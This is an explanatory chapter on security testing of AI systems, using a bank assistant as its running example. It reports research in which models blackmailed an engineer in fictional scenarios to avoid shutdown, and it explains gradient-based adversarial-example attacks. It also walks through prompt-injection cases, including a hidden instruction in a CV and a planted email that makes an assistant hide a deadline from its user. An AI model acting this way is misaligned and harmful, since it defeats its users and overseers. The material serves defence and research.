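In the surname search, a single search for O'Brien is enough to prove the fault. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes machine learning as a shift from software whose logic people can trace to statistical systems whose behaviour they have to characterise. Security testers have had to reconsider what counts as a finding.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) extends the term to attacks that involve no break-in. The paper counts it as penetration if an attacker with stated abilities can feasibly cause behaviour that defeats the system's purpose. Someone who persuades the bank's assistant to refund a payment that never happened has penetrated it, even if the servers and passwords are untouched. The wrong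 advice about stolen cards is an ordinary quality problem unless an attacker can cause it.

Their proposed report includes the number of trials, the success rate, the model version and settings, and the documents and tools available to the model. It can reach one of five verdicts:

- confirmed penetration;
- penetration only under particular conditions, such as certain tool permissions;
- behaviour that an attacker can influence, but without defeating a stated purpose;
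- a failure with no feasible attack behind it;
- no penetration observed.

The last verdict applies only to the scenarios the testers tried. Suppose they send the assistant 300 versions of an attack email and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can't confidently put the rate much below 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 such emails has a 63% chance that at least one works. This calculation assumes the attacker's emails resemble the testers', but a capable attacker will look for ones that don't.

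Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, sort findings by the evidence they require. The group works at the Chinese technology company Tencent and built an open-source scanner on this scheme. For the bank, the four kinds of evidence would look like this:

| Evidence | What the bank wants to know | How testers find out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Is the software that runs the model out of date? | Match its version against known flaws |
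| Semantic | Does the description of a tool contain a hidden instruction? | Read the description and the code |
| Behavioural | Will the assistant reveal its standing instructions? | Talk to it |
| Statistical | How well does the model resist attempts to talk it out of its rules? | Run many attacks and measure a rate |

Yang and colleagues argue that more testing cannot make up for using the wrong method. Running a version check every night for a year would not show whether the assistant leaks its instructions. The line between the last two rows is less clear in practice, because if an assistant leaks its instructions in one conversation out of fifty, testers also need to measure how often it happens. The first row is conventional security work, for which the scanner uses 1,443 rules to look for known flaws in 75 pieces of AI software.

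### Four kinds of repair

The quickest repair is a filter, a separate check on what goes into the model or comes out. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the bank can remove it if it causes trouble. But *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) points out that a filter that blocks one malicious message may let a paraphrase through. It suggests the equivalent of a regression test. Developers keep a growing list of attacks that the filter must block and a list of harmless messages that it must allow, and every update has to pass both. Passing guarantees correct behavior only on the listed messages. Without the second list, a filter that blocked everything would pass. The bank's list of harmless messages should include some from customers who quote a scam message in order to report it.

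Developers can try to correct the model itself by fine-tuning it on examples of better replies. This can reach paraphrases that a filter would miss, but it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which training on a narrow dataset, such as insecure code, made models misbehave much more broadly. In one case, the training data was a set of biographical facts that were each harmless on their own. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, so the bank might undo its supplier's repair by training the assistant on complaints.

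Developers could retrain the model from scratch without the examples that caused the fault, but they would first have to identify those examples. Retraining a large model is also expensive, and because all the weights are new, the developers have to repeat every earlier test. A bank that rents its model can't retrain it.

Unlearning aims to remove a particular piece of knowledge or ability from a model without retraining it from scratch, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped producing it on the test questions. Anthropic has described another approach, in which developers confine knowledge that could be used for harm to certain modules of a language model and can then switch those modules off. They have to plan for this before training, so it is little help with a fault found afterwards.

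### How far corrective training reaches

Patching the line of code behind the surname search fixes the search for every surname with an apostrophe. It takes experiments to find out whether fine-tuning has a similarly general effect, and some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's work on its Claude models. In 2025, the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. These scenarios involve no outside attacker, but the models are about as hard to repair as they would be if there were one.

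*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of tests across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers first tried the obvious repair, fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

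They then generated new examples with temporary instructions that led the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. The assistant had avoided the bad action in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to have caused the improvement.

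The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. Its users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave thoughtful answers. It matched the best earlier result with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 85 million, and it produced a model that did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no repair. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

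Narrow training can also make a test less informative. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the evaluation, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. When a written program passes a regression test after a repair, an engineer can check that the faulty line has changed. A model may pass because its training data resembled the test, while the wider fault remains and is harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one specific way of talking a model out of its rules. They also concede that even a score of 0% on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

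The effect of a repair also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different written specification of how it should behave, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. A supplier therefore can't assume that corrective examples that worked on one model will work on the next.

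*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they largely preserved the models' general abilities. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. In December 2026, Lindsey still judged that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.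 Broad repair is therefore possible, most clearly when developers can already measure the fault, but they can't rely on it.

### Can the repairs ever be complete?

Majumdar and Chavan's paper, from October 2026, sets out conditions under which repeated testing and repair would eventually protect a system completely. Its main theorems have machine-checked proofs. Testing proceeds in rounds, and there are three assumptions:

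- Discovery: in every round, each attack that still works has at least some fixed probability, ε, of coming to light.
- Effective repair: once testers have reported an attack, it no longer works in the next round.
- Retention: later updates never undo earlier protection.

Suppose first that the number of possible attacks is finite, N. Each attack survives a round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The probability that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of these probabilities:

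P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

The chance that any attack remains shrinks towards zero, so the repairs are eventually complete. With 1,000 possible attacks and an ε of 1%, 1,152 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of stopping them all.

The result is weaker than it sounds because ε can be extremely small. If there were 10²³⁶ working attacks, an ε of 1% would require testers to find about 10²³⁴ of them in the first round. Testers need far fewer rounds if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose they find one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round. Stopping all the attacks takes 7,485 rounds on average if each repair stops only the attack they found, but about 29 if the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family. In these terms, Kutasov and colleagues were measuring how large a family a given kind of training can cover.

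Models can also accept increasingly long inputs, which make room for new attacks, so Majumdar and Chavan consider a set of attacks that grows without limit. On the same assumptions, except that the probability of discovery may differ between attacks, every attack is eventually stopped for good, but there may never be a time when all of them are stopped. For example, if the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the defence stops the first t of them after t rounds, then attack 500 is useless from round 500 onwards, but after every round there is a next attack that still works. The theorem is therefore consistent with Apostol Vassilev's earlier proof that no fixed set of safeguards can stop every attack, because each version of the defence misses some attacks that later versions will stop.

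The proofs still hold if repairs sometimes fail and discovery gets harder over time, as long as it doesn't get harder too quickly. But they always require retention of earlier repairs, which is doubtful for trained models because fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training. Retention also takes work to check, since one successful retest proves little about a system with random outputs.

A bank may not need to stop every attack if it can make the search for the next one unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan study this separately as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender chooses how quickly to find flaws, m, and how quickly to repair them after a break-in, μ. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. Searching isn't worthwhile if

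m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is what a working attack earns per unit of time, r is how productive the search is, and c is what it costs. Faster repair can therefore make up for slower discovery. In one simulated case with cheap attacks, a defender who could pay for both suffered an average of 0.25 units of time under compromise, compared with 0.58 for one who could pay only for discovery, although the chance of a break-in was 58% for both. The inputs were illustrative, not estimates from real attacks. The formula also shows what happens when searching gets cheaper: c falls and the defender has to do more. An attacker who can have a language model write thousands of paraphrases is already searching cheaply.

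## How can a tiny change to an input alter a model's decision?

An attacker who sends the bank's assistant thousands of paraphrases is searching more or less blindly. With images, an attacker can often search more efficiently by using the model's arithmetic to work out which small changes will change its answer.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how reliably this works against deep networks, which have several layers. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. Here an image is a list x of m pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) is the label the network gives it, and l is the label the attacker wants. The search is for a change r that

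minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where ‖r‖₂, the length of the change, is the square root of the sum of its squares. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate method found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network. They called the results adversarial examples. In one set of altered photographs, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich. The average change was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

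The second condition in the formula keeps every pixel within its legal range, so the altered image is still valid. A recogniser of the kind that Sassaman and colleagues recommended would correctly accept it. To reject only the misleading images, a validation rule would have to determine what each picture really shows, which is what the bank uses the model to do. Developers can train a second model to detect altered images, but an attacker can target that model too. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten such detectors.

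Small changes chosen to mislead a model are much more effective than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also worked on other networks. Of the digits altered to mislead one small network, 20.3% also misled a smaller one, while a larger amount of random noise misled neither.

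### Many small pushes in one direction

Suppose the bank uses a very simple model to check photographed receipts for forgery. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and accepts the receipt if the total is above zero:

score = w·x + b

If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the best plan is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by

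ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Take a photograph with 10,000 pixels, weights that all have a size of 0.01, and an ε of 0.01. Each pixel adds only 0.0001, but together they add 1.0. A forged receipt that scored −0.8 now scores +0.2, and the model accepts it, although no pixel has moved by more than 1% of the brightness range. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white, which can move only one way.)

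If the attacker moved each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects on the score would cancel out. The score would typically move by about 0.01, which is 0.0001 times 100, the square root of 10,000. A shift of 0.8 would be 80 times as large, so it would practically never happen by chance.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument and tests it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits readable, raised the error rate to 99%. The shift in the model's output depends on the total size of the weights, so the number of pixels matters only if the weights don't shrink to compensate.

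A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its parts are close to linear because such parts are easier to train. They therefore treated the network as linear around the image in question and calculated the change as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the network's error on the image x, whose correct answer is y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, how fast the error would grow if that pixel got brighter, and the sign function keeps only the direction. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but the attack changes the image to raise the error instead of changing the weights to lower it.

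One such step, again with an ε of a quarter of the range, made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The paper also shows a change that made GoogLeNet, a much larger network, misclassify a photograph, though the change was no bigger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

The formula requires the model's weights, which a bank's customer would not normally have. The customer could instead compute the change on another model and hope that it also works on the bank's.

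Researchers disagree about how linear deep networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact points at which a network switches from one linear formula to another, and found more of them in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This contradicts the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The attack still works, so the gradient evidently gives a good enough direction even where the formula changes.

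### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The linear argument also leaves open why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that those patterns are good evidence. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

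E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

E means the average over all images. The feature is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

An animal's furriness might help a model recognize cats even after small changes to the image. A faint texture that happens to be common in photographs of cats might also help, but only until the image is slightly altered. Ordinary training does not favor furriness over texture.

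To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they picked a class at random, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. To a person, the dataset is full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for random guessing.

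A harsher version of the experiment gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so that every dog was labeled a cat, for example. Visible features were now consistently paired with the wrong label, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the unaltered photographs correctly. It must have learned patterns from the tiny changes that also hold in real photographs.

The result also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up similar fragile features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the harsher dataset, the kinds that learned most from it were also the most vulnerable to attacks made for the original network.

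They acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed some from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in the ordinary sense. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

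The two causes differ in how much accuracy a bank would lose by repairing its model. Removing a blind spot should not reduce accuracy, but making the model ignore a fragile feature removes evidence it was using to classify ordinary images correctly. That loss is not inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case where a perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant classifier exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

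### Printed images, malware and card fraud

An attacker who submits a digital image controls every pixel, but a forger who prints a receipt and photographs it has less control, because the paper, the light and the camera also change the pixels. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that many of them still misled a classifier. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye and colleagues searched for changes that work on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most viewpoints. Changes that still work under such varied conditions usually have to be larger and easier to see.

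With malware, the altered file must still run and do its damage. The gradient might show that lowering some feature's value would make the file look harmless, but there may be no working program with that value. Attackers still have some freedom, because a file can contain material that never runs, and they have little reason to keep the change small, since nobody looks at the bytes.

Fraud detectors are harder to fool with small changes. Suppose the bank's detector scores each card payment on 30 features, each with a weight of size 0.1. Changing every feature by 0.01 would shift the score by only 0.03, so the thief needs to make large changes to a few features. The thief can't change some of them, such as the customer's past payments. Changing others costs money, since a smaller payment may look more normal but also gives the thief less.

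### Training on attacks

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. In the notation used earlier for training, adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the average worst-case error small:

(1/n) · Σ max over δ of ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

where each element of δ is at most ε in size. The training program can't find the true worst case, so it uses the best attack it can afford.

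Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack. This reduced its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced its errors on ordinary digits. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates on attacked digits of 86% to 90%. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

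Researchers re-tested later defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found nearly all of them weaker than first reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks. Its best-known test lets the attacker change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

Carlini reused an older copy of that table in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models. The top network in that copy, from 2023, got 93.27% of ordinary images and 71.07% of attacked ones right. Its developers trained it with an extra 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists in first place a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which got about 74% of attacked images right. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on 98 models from the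 same leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have lost interest in submitting models.

The best public models still get about one attacked image in four wrong, on a task with ten classes and thumbnail-sized pictures. The score also does not guarantee robustness, because it shows only that four particular attacks failed. Measuring it takes a lot of computation because a single attack requires dozens of passes through the network, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested only a quarter of the images.

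### Guarantees from noise

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee against any attack up to a certain size. As *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) describes it, the defender adds random noise to the input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the copies (with p above one half), no change shorter than

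R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The guarantee holds because a short change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one.

If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The attack on the 10,000-pixel receipt had a length of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.0, well outside this radius. With the same noise, the radius would reach 1.0 only if 99.997% of the copies agreed. More noise would extend the radius but also make the receipt harder for the model to read.

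Certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct label and a large enough radius. It falls quickly as the required radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10, measuring the size of a change by the sum of its absolute values. One established method certifies 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 but 29.2% at 3.0.

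Since p comes from a sample, a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this chance below 0.1% in typical use but describes it as still too high where security is critical. The paper promotes a rival method without that risk, and 0.1% is a minor worry for a bank whose model already mislabels a few percent of ordinary images. The paper's more serious objection is that certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. The Laplace-bridged method is almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, but it would still be slow for a bank that processes every receipt as it arrives.

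Smoothing also works on inputs other than photographs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied it to a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. The researchers computed adversarial examples on a different model and tried them on the smoothed detector. The share it resisted was higher than its certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Part of the gap exists because the share resisted leaves out traffic that the detector had already misclassified. Even so, a low certified accuracy does not mean that attacks succeed on all the remaining inputs.

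### Proofs about a network

Formal verification tries to prove that no change within a given bound ε can alter the model's decision. For the linear receipt model, the proof is one line of arithmetic. A receipt that scores −0.8 stays rejected as long as ε‖w‖₁ is below 0.8, which with those weights means an ε below 0.008. For a deep network, the property to prove is usually local robustness, which means that every image gets the same label as a given image if no pixel differs by more than ε.

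A verifier typically starts by computing upper and lower bounds on each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁. Both replace negative results with zero, and the output is their sum. The verifier has to show that the output never exceeds 0.3. Each neuron can reach 0.2, so simple bounds allow an output of 0.4 and the proof fails.

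But the two neurons can't both be positive, so the verifier considers two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron is zero and the output is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron is zero and the output is again at most 0.2, which completes the proof. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of a small network are a problem. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that the task is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case. A verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

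Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

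The networks in the competition are small, so a success rate of 94% does not show that verification is nearly a solved problem. The largest has 138 million weights and most have far fewer, while large language models have billions. The two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have under 80,000 weights each and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

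One group of problems comes from networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with methods meant to make such proofs possible. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Largest change per colour value | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Proved correct under any such change | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
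| 2 of 255 steps | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 of 255 steps | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 of 255 steps | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 of 255 steps | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

In the first two rows, the unfinished cases leave it unclear which network is more resistant. If all of them were safe, the wide network would reach about 75% and the standard one about 73%. The last two rows use the same limit as the RobustBench test, where the best models withstand attack on more than 70% of images. A proof for about 35% of images is a stronger result, but the bank would have to accept a model that misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary images.

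A verifier is also a written program, with the usual bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could work on one machine and fail on another because the machines rounded numbers differently.

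The competition's problems that most resemble the bank's emails are a set of 1,080 about sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses 30 numbers per sentence to sort the sentences into two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The benchmark's creators generated rephrasings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. The benchmark's creators suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger models. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

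### Would an attacker bother with tiny changes?

Real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. A fraudster who wants the assistant to read £900 instead of £90 can change the figure in an image editor. A photograph can also contain written instructions for a language model, with no need for carefully chosen pixels. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team behind one verification benchmark calls the usual limits on pixel changes "handcrafted" and notes that researchers have paid less attention to real-world changes.

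Tiny changes are useful in research because they make a clean test. If a person can't tell two photographs apart, the model should give them the same label, and researchers can say this without specifying what a receipt looks like. A model that fails this test is unlikely to cope with an attacker who has more freedom. Small changes also matter when a person will see the image, because an employee might notice an edited figure but not a change of two brightness steps.

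This is a better reason to study the flaw than to rely on the guarantees, because a proof that covers two brightness steps does not protect against the image editor. Researchers are extending the guarantees to more natural changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites versions of smoothing that cover rotating or shifting an image, and one set of competition problems covers camera movements, though some are only a hundredth of a millimetre. To catch the edited receipt, the bank would do better to use ordinary code to compare the amount with its own record of the payment.

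## What happens when a program takes instructions in language, images or speech?

A customer could write on a receipt that the assistant should approve the refund at once. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. Unlike an adversarial example, which works because a model misreads an image, this attack works only if the model reads the image correctly and then treats the words as an instruction. It is possible because the assistant receives its instructions in the same form as the material it works on.

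### No grammar and no separate fields

A bank's form fixes the format and purpose of each field before a customer types anything. For example, an account number must be eight digits, and the program treats anything entered under "remarks" as a remark. Neelou's "cognitive interfaces", which interpret language, images or speech, don't fix the format or purpose of their input in advance.

Customers can report a stolen card in many ways, including in Welsh, with spelling mistakes or by photographing a letter from the police. Ordinary code can check that an email isn't too long and comes from a known address, but it can't check what the email asks for. That takes another program that interprets language, and an attacker can try to mislead that program too. In Sassaman and colleagues' terms, the assistant's input language contains almost every string of characters, and nobody knows how to write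 a recogniser that accepts only the harmless ones.

The surrounding software joins the parts of the prompt into one sequence of tokens, so the separate fields disappear. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the word "refund" gets the same embedding whether the bank or the customer wrote it. Developers usually put markers between the parts, and the model learns what they mean in training. But a marker, like all the other text, affects the output only through the model's weights, so it may not have the intended effect.

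The networks in Karpathy's 2017 essay each did one fixed job, such as sorting images into categories. A language model can take on a new job when someone describes it in English. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a 2025 talk to students, Karpathy called this Software 3.0, extending his earlier numbering of software, and told the audience that "your prompts are now programs that program the LLM". To sort texts by whether they sound positive or negative, for example, a developer could write Python code, train a network, or write a prompt with a few examples.

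If the prompt is a program, then a customer whose email ends up in the prompt has written part of the program. No bank would let customers add lines to the code behind its complaint form. Later in the talk, Karpathy called language models "quite gullible" and listed prompt injection among their security problems, though he didn't make this comparison. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a computer carries out every line of a program that it reaches, whereas a sentence in a prompt only makes some outputs more likely, which is why researchers report success rates for prompt injection.

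### A CV with hidden text

In direct prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking, the attacker is the person talking to the model. For example, a customer might tell the complaints assistant to ignore the bank's rules and reveal its standing instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that a model will later process for somebody else. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job application. Filled in a little, it goes like this:

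1. A recruiter's software contains an instruction to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job.
2. A candidate adds a line to a CV telling the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The line is hidden, perhaps in white letters on a white background.
3. The software extracts the text from the file. The colour of the letters is lost, so the hidden line now looks like all the others.
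4. The software joins the recruiter's instruction and the CV into one prompt.
5. The model computes which tokens are likely to come next, given the whole prompt. If the hidden line has enough influence, the likely continuation is an approval.
6. The software records the approval as the result of comparing the CV with the requirements.

The candidate needed no more access than any applicant has, and a recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV. David C says developers go wrong in the fourth and sixth steps, where they combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the response as if a solid boundary had separated the two. He dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022.

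An attacker may also want to keep the victim from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that had to make an assistant do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. A log of the assistant's actions would reveal the attack, but such logs are usually too long and complicated for people to check.

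### Is it like SQL injection?

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that a developer joins trusted and untrusted text, and the computer acts on the untrusted part. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because experienced web developers may assume that prompt injection has a similar fix, equivalent to the parameterised query.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently, and the programmer marks which is which. According to David C, a language model makes no such distinction, and "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise its instructions, or marking parts of the prompt as data, are attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

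David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a component that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In an example from the 1980s, a compiler had permission to write to a computer centre's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check each request against the rights of the person who made it. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because nobody can fully repair it this way. Designers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

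His argument combines a claim about how current models work with a prediction about what anyone can fix. The claim is hard to dispute, but it describes a design that designers can change. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Separating instructions from data was central to the defences against SQL injection and buffer overflows, so they set out to build that separation into language models.

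The nature of the work gives the prediction better support. A database can treat a surname as inert because it only has to compare it with other surnames, but the bank wants its assistant to act on what customers write. A request to pay a refund into a new account is data, because it comes from outside, but it is also what the assistant is supposed to handle, and a genuine customer and a thief might phrase it identically. Labelling every word with its origin would not settle which requests to grant. Screening CVs is easier, since nothing in a CV should ever count as an instruction.

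David C expects a wave of attacks like those on SQL databases if companies put language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection. Developers built SQL databases into many websites before they had dealt with injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. He also warns buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

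### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026, three independent researchers tried to prove mathematically that models of the usual design can't guarantee protection from prompt injection. Their argument, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), has three parts.

The first concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the numbers inside the model. Let z be the model's internal state for a piece of text. Trusted text produces the state z with probability P(z), and untrusted text produces it with probability Q(z). The total variation distance measures how different the two distributions are:

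TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. The best possible guesser sees z and names whichever source makes that state more likely. If half of all texts are trusted, the guesser is wrong with probability

½ Σ min(P(z), Q(z)) = ½(1 − TV)

Suppose a program has three possible states. Trusted text produces them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and untrusted text 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. The smaller percentages for each state add up to 40%. If both kinds of text are equally likely, the best possible guess about which kind produced a state is wrong half that often, or 20% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) here is 0.6. With a TV of 0.98, the guess would be wrong 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when TV is 1.

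The second part shows that untrusted text takes part in the model's decisions. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, each layer updates the state at one position by taking a weighted sum over positions in the prompt. For the bank's assistant, that sum splits in two:

Σ α·v over the bank's words + Σ α·v over the customer's words

Here v is a list of numbers computed from each word's state, and α is the attention weight, which determines how much that word counts. If the customer's words all had a weight of zero, the assistant couldn't answer the email. The sum that produces the reply also leads to any refusal, refund or request to open an account.

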